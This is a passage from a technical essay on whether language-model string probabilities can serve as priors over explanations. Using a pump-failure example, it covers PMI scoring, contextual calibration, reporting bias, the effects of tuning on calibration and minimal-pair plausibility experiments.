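These scores date from 2021 and are far below what current models achieve, but the "baseline alone" column still helps explain when the division works. On OpenBookQA, the baseline picks the right answer much less often than chance, so the right answers tend to be less probable strings than the wrong ones. Dividing by the baseline removes this bias toward wrong answers. On HellaSwag and ARC Easy, the baseline does much better than chance without using the question, so it contains information about which answer is right,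 and the division discards that information.

Holtzman and colleagues give a similar explanation for the two losses. GPT-2 generated HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many of them are strange in themselves, so a good score should account for how natural an ending is. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases from science lessons. COPA doesn't fit the pattern. Its baseline is somewhat better than chance and PMI still does better, so other effects matter too.

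Whether the right answer to an OpenBookQA question is a probable string depends partly on how the test writers wrote the wrong ones. They can write wrong answers that are common strings, but no one chooses the causes of pump failures this way. A gain on OpenBookQA therefore provides little support for removing the baseline when diagnosing a pump failure.

### Results with later models

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the benefit of PMI scoring depends on whether the prompt lists the answer choices. This table shows how many percentage points PMI scoring added to MMLU accuracy over raw scoring, with one worked example in the prompt.

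| Model | Question only | Lettered answers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3 curie | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci | +3.3 | −12.4 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | +4.1 | −10.0 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | +5.7 | −16.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | +4.4 | −12.4 |

When the prompt didn't list the answers, PMI scoring raised accuracy in nearly every test. One exception was OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA with four worked examples, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 62.6%. When the prompt listed lettered answers, PMI scoring sharply lowered accuracy for the models that could use the letters. Nearly all of a model's probability is already on the listed letters in that format, so little competition from other strings is left to correct. The baseline for a letter is its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:", which probably reflects little more than the model's general preference for some letters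 over others.

They recommend PMI scoring, or a similar correction, for base models that see only the question, and raw scoring of lettered answers for models trained to follow instructions. The first case is closer to a prior over explanations, but they based the recommendation on multiple-choice accuracy, which is weak evidence about a prior.

The pattern of gains and losses continued in the next generation of base models. Gu and colleagues compared four scores on 15 base models, the largest of which was Llama-3-70B. PMI was the best score for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, for ten on ARC Challenge and for eight on CommonsenseQA, but for none on HellaSwag or ARC Easy. They attribute its success on the first three tests to unexpected words and phrases in the answers. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still used PMI for the same three tests. By then, however, lettered answers had become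 much more accurate for strong models. Llama-3-70B scored 69.0% on ARC Challenge with PMI and 93.7% with letters.

Results from 2026 are less favourable to PMI. Qian and colleagues compared otherwise identical setups by how clearly their scores stood above chance. PMI won 66% of comparisons for the small models but only 17% for three larger ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When they compared setups by how steadily scores improved during training, PMI won only 18% even for the small models. They call the effect of size suggestive because it rests on three larger models with different training.

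*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested PMI on models that answer questions about images. In one comparison, raw scoring was right 26.6% of the time when the shorter option was correct and 93.4% when the longer one was. PMI changed these figures to 46.5% and 74.5%, which made accuracy more even but raised the average by only half a percentage point. In other comparisons, the average fell.

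### What the division removes

Bayes' rule shows why a baseline-divided score can't serve as a prior. Treat the baseline as the string's probability before the evidence, P(s), and the context c as the evidence. Bayes' rule gives

P(s|c) = P(c|s) × P(s) / P(c).

Dividing both sides by P(s) gives

P(s|c) / P(s) = P(c|s) / P(c).

P(c) is the same for every hypothesis string, so the ratio ranks strings by the likelihood, P(c|s). The prior has dropped out.

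Holtzman and colleagues state this identity and regard it as an advantage. They want a score that picks the answer that best explains the question, and the identity means that PMI should rank answers the same way scoring by premise does, with no need to reverse the sentences. The identity is exact only for a single consistent probability distribution, so a language model's PMI scores can differ somewhat from its scores by premise.

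The loss is easiest to see when there is no evidence. The context is then just the baseline prompt, so the two probabilities are equal and every string has a PMI of zero, including "the fuse blew", "somebody sabotaged the pump" and "a meteorite hit the pump". We need a prior for this situation, but one based on PMI would contain no information about pumps.

The scores can't easily be converted into probabilities either. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that the ratios can exceed 1, and in the pump table the ratio for "the fuse blew" is about 300. Turning the ratios into a distribution over all strings would mean dividing each by their total. Finding that total would take too much computation, and the result would be unreliable because models estimate the probabilities of rare strings badly. With no evidence, each of the infinitely many strings has a ratio of 1, so the total is infinite.

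If a researcher uses the ratio as a prior anyway and multiplies it by the likelihood of the button test, the result ranks the hypotheses by how well they predict the stoppage and the silent motor together, regardless of how rare each hypothesis is. In Ellis's Number Game, ranking by likelihood alone would put "97 and 16" ahead of "powers of two".

The ratio could still be useful as an estimate of the likelihood, to be combined with a prior from another source. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite work that used GPT-2 to score the input given each answer and found less variation between prompts. But P(c|s) is the probability that a writer who has stated the hypothesis also writes the evidence, which can differ greatly from the probability that the hypothesis would cause that evidence.

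This difference penalizes hypotheses that explain many things. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that an answer that suits many questions gets an artificially low PMI score, because its probability is now split among the questions. Suppose writers blame blown fuses equally often for 100 kinds of trouble and jammed impellers equally often for only two, with a stopped pump among the troubles in both cases. A stopped pump then has a probability of 0.01 given a mention of a blown fuse and 0.5 given a mention of a jammed impeller. PMI favours the impeller by 50 to one, or 3.9 nats, even though either fault would certainly stop the pump. The greater overall frequency of blown fuses would offset this in the full product P(c|s) × P(s), but the division has removed P(s).

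### A worked example

Take two hypothesis strings with the following probabilities.

| | Baseline probability | Probability given the evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| Second hypothesis | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |

The evidence makes the first string 10 times as probable as before and the second 100 times, so PMI ranks the second hypothesis higher. Given the evidence, the first string is still 100 times as probable as the second, because its baseline probability was 1,000 times as high and the evidence reduced that ratio by a factor of 10.

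Which ranking is better depends on why the baselines differ by a factor of 1,000. A baseline, like any string probability, is a mention probability times a wording probability. If the string has only one meaning m, the ratio splits into two parts:

P(s|c) / P(s|b) = [P(m|c) / P(m|b)] × [P(s|m, c) / P(s|m, b)].

If writers choose this wording equally often in both contexts, the second part is 1 and the wording cancels, as intended. The first part then measures how much more often writers mention the hypothesis after c than after b. The division has removed both the string's wording probability and the hypothesis's baseline mention probability.

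The next table splits the factor of 1,000 in four ways and shows the odds that remain if we remove only the part due to wording.

| Factor due to wording | Factor due to mention | Odds after removing wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 to 1 for the first hypothesis |
| 10 | 100 | 10 to 1 for the first hypothesis |
| 100 | 10 | even |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 to 1 for the second hypothesis |

Raw string probability gives the correct odds only in the top row, and PMI only in the bottom row. "Whirlpool bath" may be close to the bottom row when it competes with "bathtub" as a name for the same object. "A meteorite hit the pump" and "the fuse blew" are much closer to the top row, since both use ordinary wording and differ mainly in how often people give them as explanations. We can't tell which row a string belongs to from its two probabilities.

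The wording's probability doesn't always cancel either. After a page of electrical engineering, perhaps one in twenty writers who report a blown fuse would say it "ruptured", compared with one in a thousand after a bare "because". The sentence would then gain a factor of 50 from PMI because its style matches the page, even if the page provided no evidence about the fuse.

### Contextual calibration

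Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed a related correction, contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use*. As Holtzman and colleagues describe it, the method finds an adjustment that makes all the listed answers equally likely for inputs with no content, then applies the same adjustment to real inputs. The adjustment multiplies the answers' probabilities by weights and adds a constant for each answer.

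Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Given "N/A" in place of a review, it assigns 0.8 to "positive" and 0.2 to "negative". The simplest version of calibration, without added constants, divides each label's probability for a real review by these baseline values. If a review gets 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", the adjusted scores are 0.875 and 1.5, or 0.37 and 0.63 after dividing by their total. The label changes to "negative" because the review lowered the probability of "positive" from its baseline of 0.8 to 0.7.

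This simple version ranks answers in the same order as dividing by a baseline, and it discards the prior for the same reason. The full method was also meant to correct two biases that come from worked examples in the prompt, one toward the label most of them have and one toward labels near the end. Holtzman and colleagues compared contextual calibration with PMI on five tests using the largest GPT-3 model. PMI scored higher on four, and contextual calibration scored higher on film reviews, with 75.8% against 71.4%.

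The method assumes that each listed answer is equally likely when there is no evidence. This assumption is reasonable for a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but when the answers are explanations, it would make sabotage as probable in advance as a blown fuse.

The assumption also makes the prior depend on how somebody divides the possibilities into options. If the options are "an electrical fault" and "a mechanical fault", calibration gives an electrical fault a prior of one half. If they are "the fuse blew", "a relay burned out" and "the motor seized", the two electrical faults together get two thirds, though nothing about the pump has changed. One could instead calibrate to unequal probabilities, such as the failure rates in a maintenance log, but then the prior would come from the log rather than the language model.

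### Which baseline would remove only the wording?

The right number to divide by is the wording probability, P(s|m, c). In the pump example, dividing by it would leave the mention probabilities, 0.006 for the fuse fault and 0.004 for the motor fault.

A generic baseline prompt could serve the same purpose in a ranking only if writers continuing it were equally likely to express each hypothesis and worded each one as writers in context c do. The prompt "Because" fails the first condition, since people give some reasons far more often than others. An alphabetical list of faults in a pump manual comes closer to meeting it, because the list includes each fault once, however rare the fault is. But a fault might appear there as "Fuse, blown", which nobody would write after "The pump stopped because". Changing the prompt to even out the mention probabilities tends to change the wording too.

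Researchers don't agree on the baseline even for multiple-choice tests. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) calls it a mistake to leave the list of options out of a neutral baseline prompt, because a model's baseline probabilities for the options depend on how many the prompt lists. Wiegreffe and colleagues had found that including the options in the baseline prompt worked less well than leaving them out. The three scoring rules in *Consistency Without Alignment* picked the same option only about 60% of the time, so the choice of rule has large effects.

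Estimating P(s|m, c) directly is circular. It equals P(s|c) / P(m|c), so anyone who could calculate it exactly would already know the mention probability, P(m|c), that the division was meant to find. Sampling paraphrases doesn't solve this problem for long explanations, because a sample of 100 would usually miss any given one of 1,024 equally common wordings.

One could instead give a model the meaning and measure the probability of the string as a way of expressing it, but the prompt has to put the meaning into words, and those words affect the result. After "Say in your own words that the fuse blew", a model might copy the phrase or avoid it, and either response would differ from what a mechanic would write unprompted. "Say in your own words that a blown fuse cut the power" would give a different estimate for the same string and fault.

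## How often a claim is written and how likely it is to be true

If we could divide by the exact wording probability, we would be left with the mention probability, which depends on how often fuses blow and motors seize, which stoppages people write about, and how often they get the cause wrong. The mention probability is therefore not the probability that a hypothesis is true.

### From events to text

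Let q be the probability that a cause m is the true one, r the probability that a stoppage leads someone to write m when m is true, and f the same probability when m is false. The mention probability is then proportional to

q × r + (1 − q) × f.

If nobody names a false cause, f is zero, and the ratio of two mention probabilities is the ratio of the q's times the ratio of the r's. In the pump example, the fuse leads by 1.5 to one. This could be because fuses blow six times as often as motors seize, but mechanics are four times as likely to write up a seized motor as a blown fuse. Or motors could seize twice as often as fuses blow, but mechanics are three times as likely to write up a blown fuse. In the first case, the silent start button should raise the odds to 18 to one in favour of the fuse, but a prior based on mentions gives only 4.5 to one.

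False statements distort how often a claim is written most when the hypothesis is rare. Suppose sabotage causes one stoppage in 10,000 and always gets written up, while one stoppage in 1,000 leads somebody to write "sabotage" out of suspicion or as a joke. Then ten of the eleven mentions per 10,000 stoppages are false. If real sabotage were ten times rarer, the total number of mentions would hardly change. Fiction adds more mentions that don't correspond to any real stoppage.

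### Reporting bias in word counts

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" was 15 times as frequent as "was on time". Phrases such as "her eyes" and "my eye" were about 390 times as frequent as the same phrases with "spleen", although nearly everyone has eyes and a spleen.

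Their crash figures include real-world counts, so they allow a rough estimate of the size of the bias. The last column divides the phrase count by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Phrase count in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The ratios are only approximate because the web text isn't limited to American crashes or to one year. A prior based on mentions would make a plane crash 2.2 times as probable as a motorcycle crash, although motorcycle crashes were about 1,200 times as common. Reporting shifts the odds by a factor of about 2,700, or 7.9 nats, compared with the 1.1 nats contributed by the start button.

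Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as their listeners need and no more. Writers rarely mention that a man has two legs, because readers assume he does. People also write about what interests them, so a report on a forest fire is more likely to mention destroyed homes than dead chipmunks. Unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on somebody's arm, can go unmentioned, while common facts that people care about, such as brown hair, get mentioned. The bias also varies by genre. Sports pages, for example, cover matches more thoroughly than crimes.

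A hypothesis can therefore have a low mention probability because what it describes is rare, too ordinary to state or of little interest. No single correction for frequency would work for all three cases. Raising the probability of every rarely mentioned cause would improve the estimate for blown fuses, but it would also raise the estimate for meteorites, which are rare.

Repetition provides some evidence that a claim is true, but the evidence is limited. KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims from text, found "The Earth may revolve around the Sun" 327 times and the reverse 126 times. If these counts were converted to probabilities, the correct claim would get only 72%. Some of the errors may come from fiction or outdated beliefs, and others from the program misreading a denial. Gordon and Van Durme also describe an evaluation of 480 of KNEXT's claims, in which judges found claims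 extracted only once less acceptable than those extracted two or more times. Beyond two extractions, further repetition made little difference.

### Object colours and larger models

A language model might do better than a phrase count, because text also conveys obvious facts indirectly. People rarely write that humans have two legs, but "both my legs hurt" presupposes it. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

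Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, tested this with the colours of 521 common objects. They had crowd workers rate how often each object appears in each of 11 colours, and converted the ratings into a probability distribution. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", because a writer who mentions a banana's colour usually has a reason to. Writers also mention an object's colour less often when it is predictable. A colour word preceded 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

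Paik and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-2. For objects with one typical colour, the models' colour rankings correlated more strongly with the phrase counts (0.63 on average) than with the human ratings (0.40). The researchers concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn about colour.

That conclusion didn't hold up well when Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the test on much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, using the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color". The table shows how often each source gave the most typical colour of single-colour objects.

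| Source | No examples in the prompt (%) | Five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts in books | 43.9 | – |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.4 | – |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Paik and colleagues' more generous procedure, which used the best of several prompts for each object. With five examples, the two largest models' answers also correlated more closely with human ratings than with phrase counts.

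This is good evidence that large models learn that bananas are yellow. It is weaker evidence about string probability, because a writer who has written "It is known that most bananas have the color" will almost certainly continue with "yellow". A model that reproduced reporting bias perfectly would therefore give the right answer here, but it would also make "green" too probable in ordinary stories and recipes, where people rarely call a banana yellow. Liu and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that large models have learned what words like "most" signal about the colour that follows.

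"The pump stopped because" falls between these contexts. The next words normally give a cause, so a writer won't leave out the fuse merely because readers would have guessed it. But the cause need not be the usual one, and the stoppages that nobody wrote about are still missing. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly concludes that models partly overcome reporting bias, but that heavy coverage of rare and newsworthy events makes likely and unlikely events harder to tell apart.

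### Recent evidence

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and captions. People who caption a photograph rarely count the objects, say which is on the left or mention what is absent. To measure how rarely, the researchers searched several sets of captions for relevant keywords and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. They estimated that in LAION, a collection of billions of captions from the web, 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation, 0.1% contained a real negation and 1.7% gave a count. By comparison, 3.2% contained the word "black".

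On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, open models scored 54 percentage points below people on average. Using larger models, more data or translated captions from other languages did not produce these skills by default. Kamath and colleagues deliberately left out colours, which they consider easier to learn. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from common examples and apply it to rare ones, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Scale may therefore overcome reporting bias only where other text or images supply the missing information. These tests measured whether models could match captions to images, so they don't show how far off the string probabilities of explanations are.

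The study also shows how much writers' instructions affect what they mention. For the same photographs, annotators counted objects and described positions two to three times as often under the instructions for two newer datasets as under older instructions. Similarly, people would report more blown fuses on a maintenance form with a box for "cause of fault" than on a blank page.

In medicine, researchers can compare training text with records from practice. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) counted how often clinical jargon terms appeared with their meanings in several training collections. These counts correlated with how accurately models interpreted the jargon, with coefficients of 0.56 to 0.72. But a term's frequency in training text did not always match its frequency in hospital discharge notes. A model's probabilities for the possible meanings of an abbreviation may therefore be unsuitable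 as a prior on a hospital ward.

Common things are usually also much discussed, so it is difficult to separate the two. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, found that models did better on the less rare ones, which are also more famous. Among diseases with the same number of cases in the study's collection, the gap between less rare and rarer diseases fell only from 0.159 to 0.151. This suggests fame doesn't explain the whole gap, but the number of cases is an imperfect stand-in for how often a disease appears in training data, which the researchers couldn't measure. The study also cites a competing analysis that found no effect of prevalence and attributed the differences to how often medical papers mention each disease.

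### Text, events and the best response

In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish three distributions that people hope to learn from a model's output. Their example is a coin biased towards heads. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the coin lands heads 60% of the time and writers mention heads in 80% of the tosses they describe.

| Distribution | What it describes | Heads | Tails |
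|---|---|---|---|
| Text | How often writers state each outcome | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Events | How often each outcome happens | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Best response | Which guess is right most often | 1 | 0 |

The best response differs from the event distribution because a guess has to pick a single outcome. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads in 60% of cases and tails in 40% is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

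A prior should come from the event distribution. Suppose a witness gives evidence that is ten times as probable if the coin landed tails as if it landed heads. The posterior odds are 6.7 to one in favour of tails if the prior is the event distribution, which gives heads 0.6, but 2.5 to one if it is the text distribution. If the prior is based on the best response, no evidence can make tails probable, because tails starts at zero.

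The text distribution equals the event distribution if each writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully. An automatic log that recorded the tested cause of every stoppage would nearly meet this condition. Wagner and Abend list several reasons the two distributions can differ for ordinary text: the writer may consider the outcome too obvious to state, may be lying, or may have observed it badly.

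The share of people who hold an opinion can also differ from the probability that it is true. Wagner and Abend describe a model that answers whether the Earth is flat in proportion to a 2022 survey of American adults, with 80% "round", 10% "flat" and 10% unsure. These proportions measure what the respondents believed, but used as a prior, they would give a flat Earth a probability of 10%.

Agreement can also justify more confidence in a claim than the share of writers who make it. If 101 mechanics independently diagnose a pump and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of them will be right about 98% of the time. A cause named by 60% of writers might therefore deserve a probability well above 0.6. This holds only if the writers' mistakes are independent, which they aren't if all the writers learned from the same faulty manual.

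### What later training changes

A base model estimates the distribution of text, but the helpful responses used in instruction tuning come from writers who are trying to be right. Someone who knows that a coin is biased toward heads should predict "heads" on every toss. A model that perfectly matched such answers would give "heads" a probability of 1, so it would have learned the best response even though it was still trained to match text.

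Preference training goes further, because only the penalty for straying from the earlier model keeps all the probability from going to the response with the highest reward. Another model usually computes the reward after learning from human ratings. With the usual penalty, the ideal result for a string s is

P_tuned(s|c) ∝ P_start(s|c) × exp(R(s) / β),

where P_start is the string's probability before this stage, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.5 higher gains 5 nats on its competitor, a factor of about 150. The reward may be higher because the answer is correct, but also because it is polite, complete or cautious. The string probability then combines what people write with what raters like, and neither is the rate at which fuses blow.

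This affects calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Suppose tuning raises the probability of "heads" from 0.6 to 0.99. Heads is still the best guess and still right 60% of the time, but its probability is now 39 points too high. Wagner and Abend summarise research that generally found that language models are poorly calibrated and that instruction tuning makes calibration worse. They don't regard this as a defect, because a model meant to answer correctly need not vary its answers in proportion to its uncertainty. Whether or not it is a defect, a researcher who needs a prior can't use 0.99 for heads.

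Later training also reduces the variety of outputs, an effect known as mode collapse. Wagner and Abend cite findings that tuned models tend to put the relevant views into a single response, where a base model would give different views on different occasions. In a prior over explanations, this would make less popular causes almost disappear from both samples and scores. A tuned model's probabilities aren't worse for every purpose, though. In Yoshida and colleagues' search, the empty string was the most probable response much less often with the tuned models than with the base model.

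Using a base model doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a prompt can have a similar effect. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often writers continue that way. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the ideal answer is always "are", as long as that is the most frequent continuation. "Q: Why did the pump stop? A:" may also lead the model to give its best guess, while "The pump stopped because" leads it to continue the text. Wagner and Abend argue that asking a model to state its probabilities is the only common use whose goal matches the event distribution, though the stated numbers can depend on the order of the options and need not add up to 1.

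### Do true claims compress better?

Training may still favour truth. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text. True claims about a subject tend to follow from a few common principles, whereas false claims can be wrong in many unrelated ways. For example, one rule gives all the right answers to 1,000 multiplication problems. If each wrong answer is a random choice from 16 possibilities, storing 1,000 wrong answers takes 4 bits each, or 4,000 bits. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the rule and never fully learn the mistakes.

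The argument is weak when the false answers also follow a short rule. If every wrong answer is the right one plus seven, for example, compression gives little reason to favour the truth.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested both cases by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another they all followed one false rule for each type of problem.

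The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Krestnikov also reported pair accuracy, the usual measure in this field, which is how often the correct solution has a higher average log-probability per token than one particular wrong solution. The last column below includes only problems whose true and false solutions have the same length.

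| Parameters | Share, random errors (%) | Pair accuracy, random errors (%) | Share, one false rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 71.7 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 84.1 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 89.2 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 87.4 | 49.3 |

Pair accuracy makes the advantage of truth look much larger than it is, for a reason similar to surface-form competition. Each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, the correct solution is 12 times as likely as each wrong one, even though the wrong ones together have the same probability. The smaller models' low shares understate the advantage, because small models also give probability to strings that never occurred. In a related test with no errors in the training data, the smallest model gave the correct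 answer a share of only 64.1%.

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions have a small advantage over random errors. Their share of 59% corresponds to odds of 1.4 to one, or 0.36 nats. On a second set of problems, the share was 59.4% at that size, and the advantage was present from 12 million parameters upwards. The advantage remained when there were four random errors for each correct solution. The measured share was then 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give.

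Models of every size in these experiments showed no preference for the truth over a single false rule. In follow-up tests on models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, the true solution scored higher in 49.3% to 50.7% of pairs. The result was similar on Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov had replaced names consistently, for example every "France" with "Japan", where the models scored the true paragraph higher in 46% to 49% of pairs. When the false rule was more frequent than the truth, the models usually favored it. They ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs when 60% of solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were.

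It remains unclear whether compression explains the advantage over random errors. If it did, false rules that take more information to store should do worse. Krestnikov tested rules with 1, 4, 16 and 64 stored constants and found that the correct solution's share did not rise with the amount of information. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. In the current version of the paper, Krestnikov withdraws the first version's claim that the share does rise. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result, because a rule with one constant is consistently false, yet the correct solution had an advantage over it. That rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

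Predictability seems to matter more. In another experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of several false solutions appeared in the training data, a pattern the models could learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the false solution was chosen at random. Its share was still 65.1% when compared only with the false solution that the pattern selected, so the models didn't simply learn to prefer that solution. They may have shifted some probability from the correct solution to other wrong ones.

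These were small models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. The experiments also don't test the effect of reporting bias, because every problem came with a written correct solution, whereas most blown fuses are never written about. A model that fitted these data perfectly would have given the correct solutions exactly half the probability, so the extra probability these models gave them is a departure from the training objective, and better training could shrink it.

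The probability a model gives an explanation can depend on whether people make the same mistakes. If mechanics who misdiagnose a silent motor each blame a different part, the true cause may get slightly more probability than its share of mentions in the text. If they all follow a manual that wrongly blames the fuse, the error is predictable from the symptom, and there is no clear reason for a model to give it less probability than its frequency in the text.

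## Evidence that log-probabilities track plausibility

A claim's mention probability is related to its plausibility, though reporting bias and shared mistakes can make the two differ. People write about actors winning awards more often than about actors winning battles, and actors do win awards more often than battles. The best evidence that string probabilities reflect plausibility comes from experiments with closely matched pairs of sentences.

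### How a matched pair cancels wording

A minimal pair for plausibility consists of two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that one describes a more likely event. The researcher checks which sentence gets the higher log-probability. Pasternak (2026) explains in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* that such pairs help control for sentence length and the general frequency of individual tokens.

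If two unambiguous strings s₁ and s₂ have the meanings m₁ and m₂, their log-probabilities differ by

[log P(m₁|c) − log P(m₂|c)] + [log P(s₁|m₁, c) − log P(s₂|m₂, c)].

The first bracket compares the mention probabilities, and the second compares the wording probabilities. If each sentence is an equally ordinary way to express its meaning, the second bracket is close to zero, and the difference in score reflects only the difference in mention probability. A minimal pair therefore doesn't correct for reporting bias. For example, "yellow banana" and "green banana" are a well-matched pair, but "green banana" appears more often in books, even though bananas are more typically yellow.

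Some sentence pairs are more closely matched in length and word frequency than others. Swapping the nouns in "the teacher bought the laptop" gives "the laptop bought the teacher", which has the same words and therefore the same length and unigram probability. Changing "the actor won the award" to "the actor won the battle" keeps the length but replaces "award" with "battle", which may be more or less common.

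### Everyday events in single sentences

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, used both kinds of pair. Their EventsAdapt dataset has 391 items with swapped nouns, each in an active and a passive version. In some items a person acts on a thing, so the swapped sentence describes an impossible event, such as a laptop buying a teacher. In the others both nouns refer to living beings, and the swapped sentence describes an event that is only unlikely, as when "the nanny tutored the boy" becomes "the boy tutored the nanny". Their other dataset, DTFit, has 395 items like the award and the battle, where the less plausible event is still possible.

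They tested three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), both as base models and after instruction tuning. Each sentence's score was the plain sum of its token log-probabilities, which is also what a researcher would use as a log prior. The table shows how often the more plausible sentence had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how often the more plausible sentence had the higher average rating from people, who judged how common or likely each event was on a scale of 1 to 7.

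| Pairs | Mistral, base / tuned (%) | Falcon, base / tuned (%) | MPT, base / tuned (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap makes the event impossible | 95 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 93 / 93 | 100 |
| Swap makes the event unlikely | 82 / 73 | 79 / 74 | 71 / 71 | 95 |
| DTFit (award or battle) | 91 / 93 | 92 / 91 | 93 / 93 | 99 |

These are strong results for a score that nobody designed to measure plausibility. A method that ignored word order would get only half of the swapped pairs right, because both sentences contain the same words. The models must have learned something about who usually does what to whom.

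The unlikely swaps are more relevant to a prior than the impossible ones, since serious rival explanations are rarely impossible. On those pairs, the base models scored the less plausible sentence higher 18% to 29% of the time, compared with 5% for people. DTFit also contains only possible events, yet the models did much better on it. One likely reason is that "award" often appears with "actor" in all kinds of text, whereas both versions of the swapped sentence contain "nanny", "tutored" and "boy", so only the grammar shows which is more plausible.

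Instruction tuning mostly made little difference, though Kauf and colleagues had thought it might bring the scores closer to people's expectations by reducing reporting bias. For Mistral and Falcon, it lowered accuracy on the unlikely swaps. Much of that drop came from active-voice sentences, which suggests that superficial features may affect the tuned models' scores more than the untuned models' scores.

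### Scoring compared with asking

They also asked the models directly, with four differently worded prompts. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four. Mistral's results on the unlikely swaps depended heavily on the prompt.

| Method | Chance (%) | Mistral, base (%) | Mistral, tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 50 | 82 | 73 |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 50 | 63 | 84 |
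| Yes or no, with a definition of plausibility | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 50 | 46 | 61 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 25 | 14 | 46 |

The last method has a lower chance level because the model had to answer correctly for both sentences. Kauf and colleagues conclude that log-probabilities are the more reliable measure, although the best prompt for the tuned Mistral model outperformed log-probabilities. They tested no model above 7 billion parameters and expected that larger models might do better.

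Later results suggest that string probability doesn't beat prompting for every larger model. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. For example, if Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is right, and the version with "DRINKS" in capitals is wrong. String probability beat chance for all 17 models and beat prompting for the smaller ones. For three of the larger models, all from Google's Gemma 4 family, prompting the model to choose the better sentence was far more accurate than string probability.

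Pasternak attributes this to style. Models rarely produce emphasis without a cue from the preceding text, so both sentences in a pair are improbable for a reason unrelated to their meaning. Replacing the capitals and other standard markers with random symbols reduced the accuracy of string probability proportionally more than the accuracy of the choice between two sentences. An odd style can therefore make a matched-pair comparison less reliable even when both sentences share it. These pairs test emphasis rather than plausibility, but the same problem could affect explanations written in an unusual format, such as the fault codes in a maintenance log.

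### The same sentence in different contexts

The second experiment by Kauf and colleagues used the same sentence each time and changed the one before it. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd on its own. It makes sense after a sentence about the girl dressing up as a canary, but not after one that says she was a cute child. The dataset has 100 such items, each with a control sentence that describes something plausible. In this example, the control sentence is about an actual bird.

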